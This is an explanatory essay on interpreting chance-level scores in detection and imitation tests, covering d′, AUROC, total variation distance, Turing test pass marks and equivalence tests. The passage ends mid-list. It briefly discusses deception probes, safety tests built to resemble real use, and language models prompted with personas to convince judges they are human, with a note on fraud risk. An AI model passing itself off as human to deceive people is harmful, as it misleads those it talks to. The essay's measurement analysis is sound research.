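# Setting pass thresholds when perfect performance looks like chance

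## When is a score at chance the best possible result?

Many tests in artificial intelligence measure how well a judge can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as human-written and machine-written texts, real and synthetic faces, or ordinary use of a chatbot and a safety test that imitates it. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or a language model. The result is usually a percentage of right answers, which readers compare with the chance level, the score a judge would get by guessing.

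Suppose a detection program judges 100 pairs of texts. Each pair has one text by a person and one by a machine, in random order, and the program has to pick the human one. It picks correctly 50 times, which is no better than flipping a coin. That score is a perfect result for the company that built the writing machine and a total failure for the company that built the detector.

### Whose success the score measures

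Both companies are right about their own product. The writing machine imitates, so its best possible result is that the judge does no better than chance, while the detector's is 100 right answers out of 100.

The two roles are at least as old as the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which, while the machine tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Turing's forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right is a target for the machine. Engineers later turned the same contest into a training method. One neural network generates images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes an ideal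 outcome in which the second network can no longer tell the two sources apart and gives every image a probability of one half of being real.

The imitator can also be an honest party hiding something from an attacker. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) discusses "honeywords", decoy passwords that a server stores next to a user's real one. Someone who steals the list has to guess which password is real, and the defender wants that guess to be no better than chance.

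Anyone setting a pass mark has to state whose success it measures. Requiring that at most 55% of judgments be correct is reasonable for an imitation but absurd for a detector. A safety test meant to look like real use should be judged as an imitation, while a deception probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to score how likely the model is to be deceiving, should be judged as a detector.

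An imitator's score also measures only how closely it resembles what it imitates. In *A moral Turing test*, people guessed whether a person or a model had written a moral justification. They were right 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with the more advanced davinci-003, so the better model was, if anything, easier to spot.

### Four explanations for 50 out of 100

The maker of the writing machine would like a score of 50 out of 100 to show that no difference exists between the machine's texts and the person's. If every possible text is exactly as likely to come from the machine as from the person, no judge can beat guessing. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) uses this idea to test whether two sources match. The test mixes samples from both, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and scores it on the rest. Accuracy should stay near chance if the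 sources match, and rise above chance if they differ and the classifier detects the difference.

A score at chance may mean that the judge is too weak to notice a real difference between the sources. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people identified the author of questionnaire answers correctly 76% of the time, so the answers did differ, but automatic detectors performed at chance. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people with exceptional face-recognition skills on pairs of one real and one synthetic face. Without training, they picked the synthetic face 54% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. A separate group with the same skills picked it 64% of the time after spending about five minutes learning the telltale flaws of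 synthetic images.

Something similar seems to hold for writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. It also reports that people who use language models daily for their own writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Both the texts and the readers differed, so this comparison is looser than the one with faces.

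The sample may also be too small. A judge who would be right 55% of the time in the long run will get 50 or fewer right out of 100 pairs nearly one time in five. Published studies sometimes also have few judges. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes findings of near-chance accuracy for seven university instructors looking at machine-generated student questions, and difficulty for eight peer reviewers looking at surgical abstracts. Even if each person judged many items, seven instructors are a small sample from which to generalise about instructors.

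Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, worked at a larger scale, with 251 judges and 1,999 paired comparisons. The judges preferred one kind of text 54% of the time, and a standard test rejected guessing at p = 0.000243. In a run of 100 pairs, a 54–46 split would have looked like nothing. (The test treats the comparisons as independent, although all the texts came from 21 writers, so the true evidence is probably weaker than that p-value suggests.)

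Tabach's design also illustrates the remaining explanation, that the labels are wrong. The judges had to choose the text "written by a human", but both writers in every pair had access to the same AI chatbot. They differed in that only one had been warned that a detection tool would scan the submission. Tabach scored the answers against that difference and found an effect. If someone had randomly labelled one text in each pair "human" and the other "machine", the score would have been about 50% whatever the judges could see.

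If only some answers are mislabelled, the best possible score drops, but not all the way to chance. For example, people paid online to write the "human" half of a test may submit some answers written by a chatbot. If that happens in 40 of 100 pairs, a flawless judge can only guess on those 40 and will score about 80. Every imitation tested against these answers will then look better than it is.

### The basic measures

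A percentage of right answers hides which mistakes the judge makes. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, participants took a single-item test, in which the judge sees one item and says which kind it is. They attributed 61% of human texts and 53% of AI texts to the right source. Scaled to 100 texts of each kind, the counts look like this:

| | Judged AI | Judged human | Total |
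|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI texts | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Human texts | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (53 + 61)/200, or 57%. If the goal is to detect AI text, the true-positive rate (also called recall) is the share of AI texts that the judge flags, 53%, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the judge flags, 39%. The base rate is the share of all texts that are AI-written, which is 50% here because the two rows are the same size.

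Someone who flags texts at random will flag both kinds equally often, whether the rate is 10% or 90%. The gap between the two rates, 14 points in this table, shows how well someone can tell the two kinds apart.

Psychologists often express the gap as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two kinds of item as the judge perceives them, in standard deviations. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual formula:

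d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. For the table, z(0.53) is 0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279, so d′ is about 0.35. The study reports an average of 0.40, but averaging d′ over individuals gives a slightly different number from computing it from pooled percentages. d′ is useful because it separates ability from a leaning towards one answer. The participants leaned towards "human", which raised their scores on human texts and lowered them on AI texts.

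Many detectors return a graded score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to flag. The common summary of their performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives the most usable definition of AUROC, as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yes-or-no answers such as those in the table show performance at only one threshold, so they do not determine an AUROC. If the judge's impressions of the two kinds follow normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.35 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

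### When chance is not 50%

Guessing is correct 50% of the time when there are two equally likely options, 25% of the time when one real password is mixed with three decoys, and 1/n of the time when there are n equally likely options. In a paired test, the judge sees one item of each kind and says which is which, so the two options are equally likely if the order is random. In a single-item test, they are equally likely only if the experimenter supplies equal numbers of each kind.

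When one kind of item is more common than the other, a coin flip is still right half the time, but a judge who knows which kind is more common can do better by always naming it, without looking at any items. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) points out that when 95% of cases are negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but finds no positives. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds, is only 50%.

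Researchers do make this mistake. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a method with 97% accuracy on data where always naming the more common class would score 99%, and mentions several papers whose methods scored below that trivial baseline. If only 5% of the texts were AI-written, the accuracy of the participants in the table above would rise from 57% to about 61% with no change in skill, while always answering "human" would score 95%.

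### How well the best possible judge could do

A score describes a particular judge. The maker of an imitation would rather know how well any judge could do, and for equal base rates there is an exact answer. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the two distributions. To compute it, take each possible item, find the difference between the probabilities that the two sources give it, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The best possible judge of single items is then right with probability

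1/2 + TV/2.

Take an artificially small case in which the only thing a judge can observe about a text is how it opens.

| Opening | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anecdote | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Definition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so TV is 0.3 and the formula gives 65%. Counting directly gives the same figure. The best rule is to answer "human" for an anecdote and "machine" for a definition. A question is equally likely from either source, so both answers work equally well, and we can assume the judge says "human". The judge is then right on 80% of human texts and 50% of machine texts, which averages to 65%.

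Any rule amounts to choosing a set of items to call "machine". Its accuracy is one half, plus half the gap between how often machine texts and human texts fall in that set. The gap is widest when the set contains exactly the items that the machine produces more often, and it then equals the total variation distance (TV). *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) sets out a version of this argument. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) states the same limit as an error rate. With equal base rates, the lowest possible error is half the overlap of the two distributions. In the example, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the lowest possible error is 35%.

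*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to detectors. Any detector's false-positive rate and its rate of missed AI texts must add up to at least 1 − TV. This holds for one text at a time. TV grows when the judge sees several texts from the same source, and even a pair of texts, one of each kind, gives the judge more information than a single text. The ideal judge in the example would sort 69.5% of such pairs correctly.

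Equal base rates matter here too. If people had written 90% of the texts in the example, the best rule would be to answer "human" every time, even to a definition, because definitions by people (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all texts) would still outnumber definitions by the machine (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The best possible judge would score 90%, the same as someone who answered "human" every time without reading the texts, even though the two distributions would be as far apart as before.

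Nobody knows the true distribution of human prose, so in practice we infer TV from scores, which give only a lower bound. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) calculates this bound by adding a classifier's accuracies on the two classes, subtracting 1, and then subtracting an allowance for sampling error. For the table of human and AI texts, the bound is 0.53 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.14 before the allowance. For a judge at chance it is zero, which holds for any pair of distributions. A high score can therefore prove that a difference exists, but a chance score doesn't limit how large the difference could be. Showing that a difference is small requires another kind of statistical test, called an equivalence test.

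### Scores below chance

A judge who always gave the opposite of the best answer would score 1/2 − TV/2, or 35% in the example. That judge can tell the two sides apart as well as the best judge can, but swaps their labels.

In experiments by Gray and colleagues, untrained volunteers of ordinary ability picked the synthetic face in only 42% of pairs, reliably below chance. Their answers, reversed, would have been right 58% of the time. On single faces, their average d′ was about −0.49 in one group and −0.47 in the other. They saw something in the synthetic faces and took it as a sign that the faces were real. One proposed explanation is that the generator produces faces close to the average, which look familiar.

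The same reversal works for graded scores. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes that changing the sign of a score turns an AUROC below one half into 1 minus that AUROC. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, describe a classifier with an AUROC of 0 as a perfect inverse classifier.

Chance is therefore in the middle of the scale, and an imitation can miss it on either side. If the pass mark requires only that judges be right no more than half the time, the synthetic faces pass easily, because their win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge takes the imitation for the real thing, is 58%. But they are still distinguishable from photographs, and a viewer who learns to distrust the more convincing face will start to catch them. A win rate of 58% may suit a forger who needs to fool people once, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants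 synthetic faces to stand in for real ones.

The effect also depends on the generator. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used faces from a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator. They found no sign that people judged these faces to be real more often than real faces. Their participants correctly classified 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices.

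A low score on one kind of item is weaker evidence of reversal. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised only 44.6% of truthful AI-written texts as machine-made. Reversed discrimination could produce that score, but so could a general habit of answering "human". If the same people had called 40% of human texts machine-made, they would have been telling the two kinds apart slightly better than chance. A paired test removes this ambiguity because the judge has to call one item in every pair the imitation.

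Judges can be consistently wrong, so scores above and below chance can cancel when averaged. The trained super-recognizers picked the synthetic face in 64% of pairs, and the untrained ordinary volunteers did so in 42%. Pooling equal numbers of the two groups would give 53%, which is close to chance, even though one group could often identify the synthetic faces and the other tended to mistake them for real.

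## What score counts as passing a Turing test?

Alan Turing proposed a comparison and never set a percentage pass mark, though many accounts credit him with one of 30%. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to decide which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. The interrogator has only two possible verdicts. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

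Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's part as when a man and a woman play. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, reads that question as the scoring rule, so the game between the man and the woman sets the pass mark. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, the machine has to as well, and testers have to play the human version first to find that figure.

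### From a forecast to a pass mark

The percentage comes from later in the paper, where Turing explains his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time. In the same paragraph, he forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and he briefly defended conjecture as a guide to research. The 70% figure is thus a prediction about how well computers would play, and nothing in the passage makes it the line between passing and failing.

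An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, and by 2014 that 30% had become a pass mark. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute typed conversations. The program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy, and its developer said that at that age the character could reasonably not know everything. At an event in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%. Convincing nine would have been exactly 30%, which fails under the university's wording. With so few judges, the result is compatible with a long-run rate from about 19% to 51%.

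*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) calls the 30% rule a misinterpretation of Turing's forecast. *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) also objects that the forecast was about a game with only two verdicts, so the 30% does not carry over to the London test. The London judges talked to a person and a machine side by side, as Turing described, but they could also answer that both were human or that both were machines.

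The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition founded in 1991, offered a silver medal and $25,000 to a program that convinced half of a jury that it was human, according to Temtsin and colleagues. A program could win the medal without matching a real person's score.

### A bet with written rules

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and their terms are far more detailed. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) calls for three judges, three human "foils" whom the judges do not know, and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, a total of 24 hours per trial. The foils and the computer may invent life stories. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines or genetic engineering.

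The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The first condition sets an absolute mark that doesn't account for how often the judges call the real people human, so it would be easy to reach with very trusting judges and nearly impossible with very suspicious ones. The ranking corrects for this, because a judge who distrusts everybody still has to rank somebody first.

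Even a perfect imitation could easily fail, though. Suppose judges decide independently and call real people human 67% of the time. A computer they could not tell from a person would convince at least two of three judges in about 75% of trials, and so fail the first condition in about a quarter of them. If the judges could not tell any of the candidates apart, the computer would have at least a one-half chance of meeting the ranking condition, and a higher chance the more often medians tie. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029, and each extra session gives a computer another chance to pass by luck.

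### Why the two forms need different marks

Giunti replaces these numbers with a single principle. The machine passes if judges call it human at least as often as they call a person human. The score needed to pass therefore depends on the form of the test.

Let *m* be the share of games in which the judge calls the machine human, and *h* the share in which the judge calls the person human. In the three-party form, which is a paired test, the judge talks to both and has to choose one of them as the human. Every verdict therefore calls exactly one of the two human, so

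*m* + *h* = 1.

The forced choice makes *h* equal to 1 − *m*, so *m* is at least *h* exactly when *m* is at least 1/2. The 50% mark needs no further argument.

In the two-party form, a single-item test, the judge talks to one party, who may be a person or a machine. The rate at which judges call machines human (*m*) no longer determines the rate at which they call people human (*h*). Trusting judges might call 90% of people and 85% of machines human, while suspicious ones might do so for 40% and 38%. A machine still passes if *m* ≥ *h*, but nobody knows *h* in advance, so the experimenter has to run the same test on real people and use their score as the threshold.

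In Giunti's example, judges call a machine human 50% of the time and call people human 75% of the time. The machine would have to reach 75% to pass, even though 50% looks like parity. If half of the conversations are with people, the judges are right in 75% of those and 50% of the rest, or 62.5% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

For machines that fall short, Giunti divides the machine's rate by the mark, which gives 50/75, or 0.67, in the example. In the three-party form the mark is 50%, so the 30% rate that Turing forecast scores 30/50, or 0.6. Giunti suggests that Turing's number is less arbitrary than it looks because it corresponds to six-tenths of full parity.

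The ratio is convenient but can mislead. A machine judged human 10% of the time, against 15% for people, also gets 0.67, although judges facing equal numbers of each would be right only 52.5% of the time. Ratios from the two-party and three-party forms are also not on the same scale. Turing forecast that judges in the three-party game would choose the person 70% of the time and the machine 30%, so dividing the machine's rate by the person's, as in the two-party form, would give 0.43.

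The analysis also undermines the claim about Goostman. Because the judges could give both parties the same label, the test was really a two-party test with two conversations running at once. Its pass mark should have been the rate at which those judges called people human. The organisers' report did not include that figure, so, as Giunti points out, nobody can tell how close 33% came.

A study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2024 made a similar mistake with better data. They ran five-minute two-party conversations and used a 50% mark, and on that basis claimed a pass for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which judges called human 54% of the time. They had also measured the rate for people. Temtsin and colleagues give the results as rates of correct identification, from which the other figures in this table follow:

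| | Called human | Ratio to the human rate | Judges' accuracy if half the parties are people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 67% | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.81 | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 58.5% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 0.33 | 72.5% |

Giunti's criterion requires a machine to be judged human as often as people are. In GPT-4's experiment that rate was 67%, and GPT-4 fell 13 points short. A 50% threshold would have passed both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though judges told GPT-3.5 from people somewhat more easily than GPT-4. GPT-4o later scored 77% in a two-party test, which is above 67%, but its score should be compared with the rate for people in its own experiment.

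A fixed 50% threshold can also be too strict. If the judges had been so suspicious that they called only 40% of people human, a machine they called human 45% of the time would have failed despite doing better than real people.

### Early three-party tests

Large language models did poorly in their first three-party tests. The philosopher Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría had ten judges chat with a person and with GPT-4, and nine of them identified both correctly. Ten trials is very few, and Giunti disputes how much they can show.

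Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They recruited students and other members of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, excluded people from computer science and philosophy from the machine game, and let each judge talk for as long as they liked. GPT-4-Turbo was the machine, and 36 of the 37 judges identified it.

Temtsin and colleagues also played the original game between a man and a woman, to get the pass mark that Copeland's reading requires. Judges identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. On this scoring, GPT-4-Turbo would have passed if judges had been right in no more than about 43% of its games, but they were right in 97%. Since 43% was not significantly different from chance, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that future testers could skip the human game and use 50%. But with only 37 games, the true figure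 could be anywhere from about 29% to 59%. Another group of men might also be better or worse at passing as women, in which case Turing's comparison would give a pass mark well away from 50%.

The instructions they gave the model probably mattered too. They told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university, use formal language, answer in up to two sentences, and make frequent grammatical errors. Giunti makes the fair point about such tests in general that a language model's behaviour varies so much with its instructions that failing with one prompt doesn't show that the model can't pass.

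### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Two years after the GPT-4 study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported a much larger test. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played up to eight rounds, half as judge and half as the human "witness" whom another participant questioned. The judge had up to five minutes to chat with a human witness and an AI system in side-by-side windows before deciding which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

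The two main systems were GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In some games, a short prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it useful background such as recent news. In other games, the prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after exploratory trials of five prompts and seven models. They then collected new games for the main experiments, so the selection should not have inflated the results.

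In the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the software delayed the AI's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing, at roughly 0.3 seconds per character typed. It also prevented players from pasting text into the chat. Jones and Bergen discarded games in which the judge had not exchanged at least two messages with each witness.

ELIZA served as a control because, if judges had chosen at random, every system, including ELIZA, would have won about 50% of its games. The table gives the AI systems' wins (games in which the judge chose the AI as the human) and losses.

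| AI system | Undergraduates, wins–losses | Prolific, wins–losses | Overall win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74–33 | 111–36 | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 49–59 | 90–49 | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 14–39 | 33–37 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18–47 | 32–44 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 11–49 | 20–53 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9–45 | 18–53 | 21.6% |

Judges did significantly better than chance against ELIZA in both groups, so they could detect at least a crude machine. Whether that is enough to support a claim of no difference for the other systems is a separate statistical problem. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half of its games in both groups.

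Llama's 56% is an average: it won 65% of its games against the Prolific participants and 45% against the undergraduates. The undergraduates were harder to fool in general. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were more accurate than the Prolific group with nearly every kind of question.

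The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Temtsin and colleagues had already objected to the 2024 study on the grounds that a chatbot's success might be due to the people who engineered its prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from human-written rules, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This seems a sound defence of the claim that these models can pass, but it means that the pass belongs to a model together with a prompt, so a report of the score should name both. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what doing so would take.

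Five minutes is less than the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues had recommended for a test with a 50% mark. Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona instead. Each judge held two conversations at once, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59.3%), Llama won 84 of 151 (55.6%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8%). GPT-5's margin over 50% was only just significant after correction for multiple tests.

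Both models stayed above 50% in the longer games, but it is harder to tell whether the extra time helped the judges. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific to GPT-5's 59% could be due to the extra time or the change of model. The comparison is cleaner for Llama, since the model and the recruitment site stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, though a fall of that size could still be sampling error. In the short games, judges were more accurate against Llama the longer they talked, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference.

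Time alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between these results and Temtsin and colleagues' 97%. GPT-4o without the persona lost 78% of its games even at five minutes, and it is more closely related to GPT-4-Turbo than the winning models are. Both the newer models and the slangy persona probably contributed.

### Is 73% a pass?

GPT-4.5 clearly passes the Turing test by Giunti's absolute criterion. Judges chose it as the human in 73% of games and the actual human in 27%. Giunti wrote that the preprint's results, if confirmed, would be the first experimental demonstration of a machine meeting this criterion.

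Jones and Bergen also describe the test as one of indistinguishability, and 73% looks much worse by that standard. If the judges' verdicts were reversed, as with the answers about the synthetic faces, they would identify the human in 73% of GPT-4.5's games. Without any reversal, the verdicts identified the human in 77% of games with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 with its persona was therefore almost as easy to tell from a person as ELIZA was, measured by how much information the verdicts contain.

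Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a result significantly different from that of real people might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They respond that people also differ from one another. If two people competed as witnesses, one might seem more human because of personality or manner of expression. They argue that an AI system need only seem more human than most people do, just as it might write better poetry than most people.

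This point is reasonable for individuals but not for people as a group. A charming, quick-witted person might well beat other people 73% of the time in such a game, and nobody would conclude that they weren't human. But if both witnesses were people chosen at random, neither would have an advantage on average, so the expected score would be exactly 50%. GPT-4.5 could therefore pass for one unusually convincing person, but the results rule out that it behaved like a randomly chosen participant.

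The experiments can't show how unusual a person would have to be to match GPT-4.5's score of 73%. The human witnesses competed only against machines, and each played about four games, far too few to measure one person's win rate. Games with two human witnesses would show how people score against each other. If one person in five scored above 73% in those games, GPT-4.5's score would look unremarkable, but if nobody did, it would suggest that the model was doing something people don't do.

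### Why an imitation can beat the real thing

A machine can score above 50% without being more human than a person because, according to Jones and Bergen, judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. The machine can win by matching a judge's idea of a person more closely than the actual person does, or by differing more from the judge's idea of an AI.

Some of the evidence comes from ELIZA's wins. Judges who chose it often cited traits they did not expect from an AI, such as sarcasm or rudeness. ELIZA didn't seem much like a person to them, but it seemed even less like a modern chatbot. The way judges reached verdicts in general is further evidence. They mentioned language style in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the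 more reliable grounds for a correct verdict. To win, a model has to hide how much it knows, and a young, quiet persona is a good excuse for short, ignorant answers. Goostman's developers had used the same device.

Something similar may explain why ordinary volunteers preferred synthetic faces to real ones in the experiments by Gray and colleagues. In both cases, the imitation seems to have matched people's expectations better than the real faces or people did. The comparison is limited because GPT-4.5's judges could ask questions to probe for weaknesses, which is impossible with a face, and they still chose wrongly. The effect is also not general. Ivory and colleagues found no sign of it for faces from another kind of generator, and it disappeared when GPT-4.5 was used without its persona.

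If a machine's score depends on what judges expect, the score can change while the machine stays the same. Once enough people learn that chatbots can write in lower-case slang, judges will stop treating that style as evidence of a person. Jones and Bergen expect Turing test results to shift in this way. Their judges got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to discover that their instincts were misleading them. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a model ignore its instructions, but few people did either, and it is unclear whether the tactics worked or whether more skilful judges happened to use them.

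### Which criterion suits which purpose

For someone worried about deception, the relevant measures are how often people believe the machine and how much harm each success does, not whether it matches humans. The target of a fraud usually talks to one party, has no real person alongside for comparison, and may not suspect a machine. A fraudster who can contact a million people would profit from a 30% success rate, and probably from 3%. The danger keeps growing as the score rises, including above 50%. The 2014 organisers had a stronger case on these grounds than on their reading of Turing. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, called the result a wake-up call about cybercrime in the University of Reading's announcement. A program that fools a third of alert judges in five minutes is a fair reason for concern, whether or not it passed the test.

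A company that wants a chatbot to stand in for a person needs customers to accept the chatbot at least as readily as they accept its staff, which is Giunti's criterion. The pass mark is the staff's score, since some customers will suspect real employees of being machines. A chatbot that scores higher than the staff still passes. The test also has to resemble the job. A chatbot posing as an introverted 19-year-old who writes in slang did very well in casual chats between strangers, but would do less well on a bank's help line. Jones and Bergen describe their test as a measure of substitutability, but they demonstrated substitution only in short, casual conversations.

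Turing proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines can think. The one-sided rule also makes sense for that purpose, because a machine that fooled interrogators more often than a man imitating a woman would hardly be a worse candidate for thinking. But a win rate gives little information about why judges were fooled. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which is not the kind of problem-solving he thinks Turing had in mind. He and Jones conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and should be only one piece of evidence about intelligence.

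The strictest criterion applies to anyone who needs a model to behave as people do, for example to replace human participants in a pilot study or to generate realistic conversations for testing other software. For them 73% is as bad as 27%, because either score means that the model's conversations differ systematically from people's. They need a win rate within a narrow band around 50%. With a band of 45% to 55%, every system in the table above fails on its overall score, and Llama with the persona comes closest, missing by about one point. Even a score within the band would not be enough if the model played the same character every time. Each judge in the 2025 experiments met the persona twice, once with each model. Jones and Bergen checked whether the second meeting was easier and found no significant effect, but a researcher who read a thousand conversations with the same introverted teenager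 would notice the repetition.

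## Does failing to beat chance prove there is no difference?

Showing that a win rate lies within a narrow band around 50% is hard, and many testers use an easier rule. If the judges did not do significantly better than chance, the testers conclude that the judges could not tell the imitation from the real thing. Under this null-result rule, the imitation passes by default, and running fewer trials makes it more likely to pass.

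Suppose an imitation wins 40% of its pairs in the long run, so judges are right 60% of the time, and it passes if a one-sided test at the usual 5% level doesn't show that judges beat chance. It passes 87% of the time with 20 pairs, 38% with 100, and about 0.2% with 500. *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues) gives an extreme example, in which two young people and two older people happen to have identical average ratings. The difference is exactly zero, but the sample is too small to support any conclusion, as it would be in a Turing test with one win and one loss.

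Researchers often make the mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based the claim on such a result.

Jones and Bergen had the same problem with GPT-4.5 when it played without its persona. Among the Prolific participants, it won 32 of 76 games, or 42.1%. Judges who were guessing would produce a score that low about 9% of the time (P = 0.09), so the result was not significantly below chance, and Jones and Bergen called the model's win rate in that group indistinguishable from humans'. But the 90% interval for the win rate runs from about 33% to 51%, which fits both judges who were guessing and judges who could pick the person two times out of three. At the same rate in 760 games, the model would have won 320, and P would have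 been below 0.00001. The model did fail among the undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen concluded that it does not pass reliably without the persona.

### The dispute over ten trials

A very small test can still find a difference if the difference is huge. In Restrepo Echavarría's experiment, judges identified GPT-4 correctly in nine of ten trials, and Restrepo Echavarría put the probability of this result under guessing at less than 1%. That is right for exactly nine correct answers, which have a probability of 10/1,024, or 0.98%. But a significance test must also include more extreme results, in this case ten correct answers, and a test for a difference in either direction must include zero and one as well. The total probability is then 22/1,024, or 2.15%.

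Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, uses this second figure and replies that the experiment rejects guessing at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The result is compatible with long-run accuracies from 56% to 99% at the 5% level and from 49% to 99% at the 1% level. Giunti is right that we can learn almost nothing about the size of the difference from ten trials. But most researchers use the 5% level, and by that standard the judges did better than chance.

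The experiment would have been much less useful if GPT-4 had done better. Eight correct answers out of ten give P = 0.11, which counts as a pass under the null-result rule, so the machine fails only if the judges get at least nine right. If the judges' true accuracy had been 70%, the figure in Turing's forecast, the machine would have passed in 85% of such experiments.

### How to show that a difference is small

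No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, researchers can instead test whether any difference is too small to matter. They need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no difference, and they have to fix it before they see the data. For a win rate in a paired test, the procedure is as follows:

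1. Choose the margin. A margin of ±10 points means that any true win rate between 40% and 60% is close enough to 50%.
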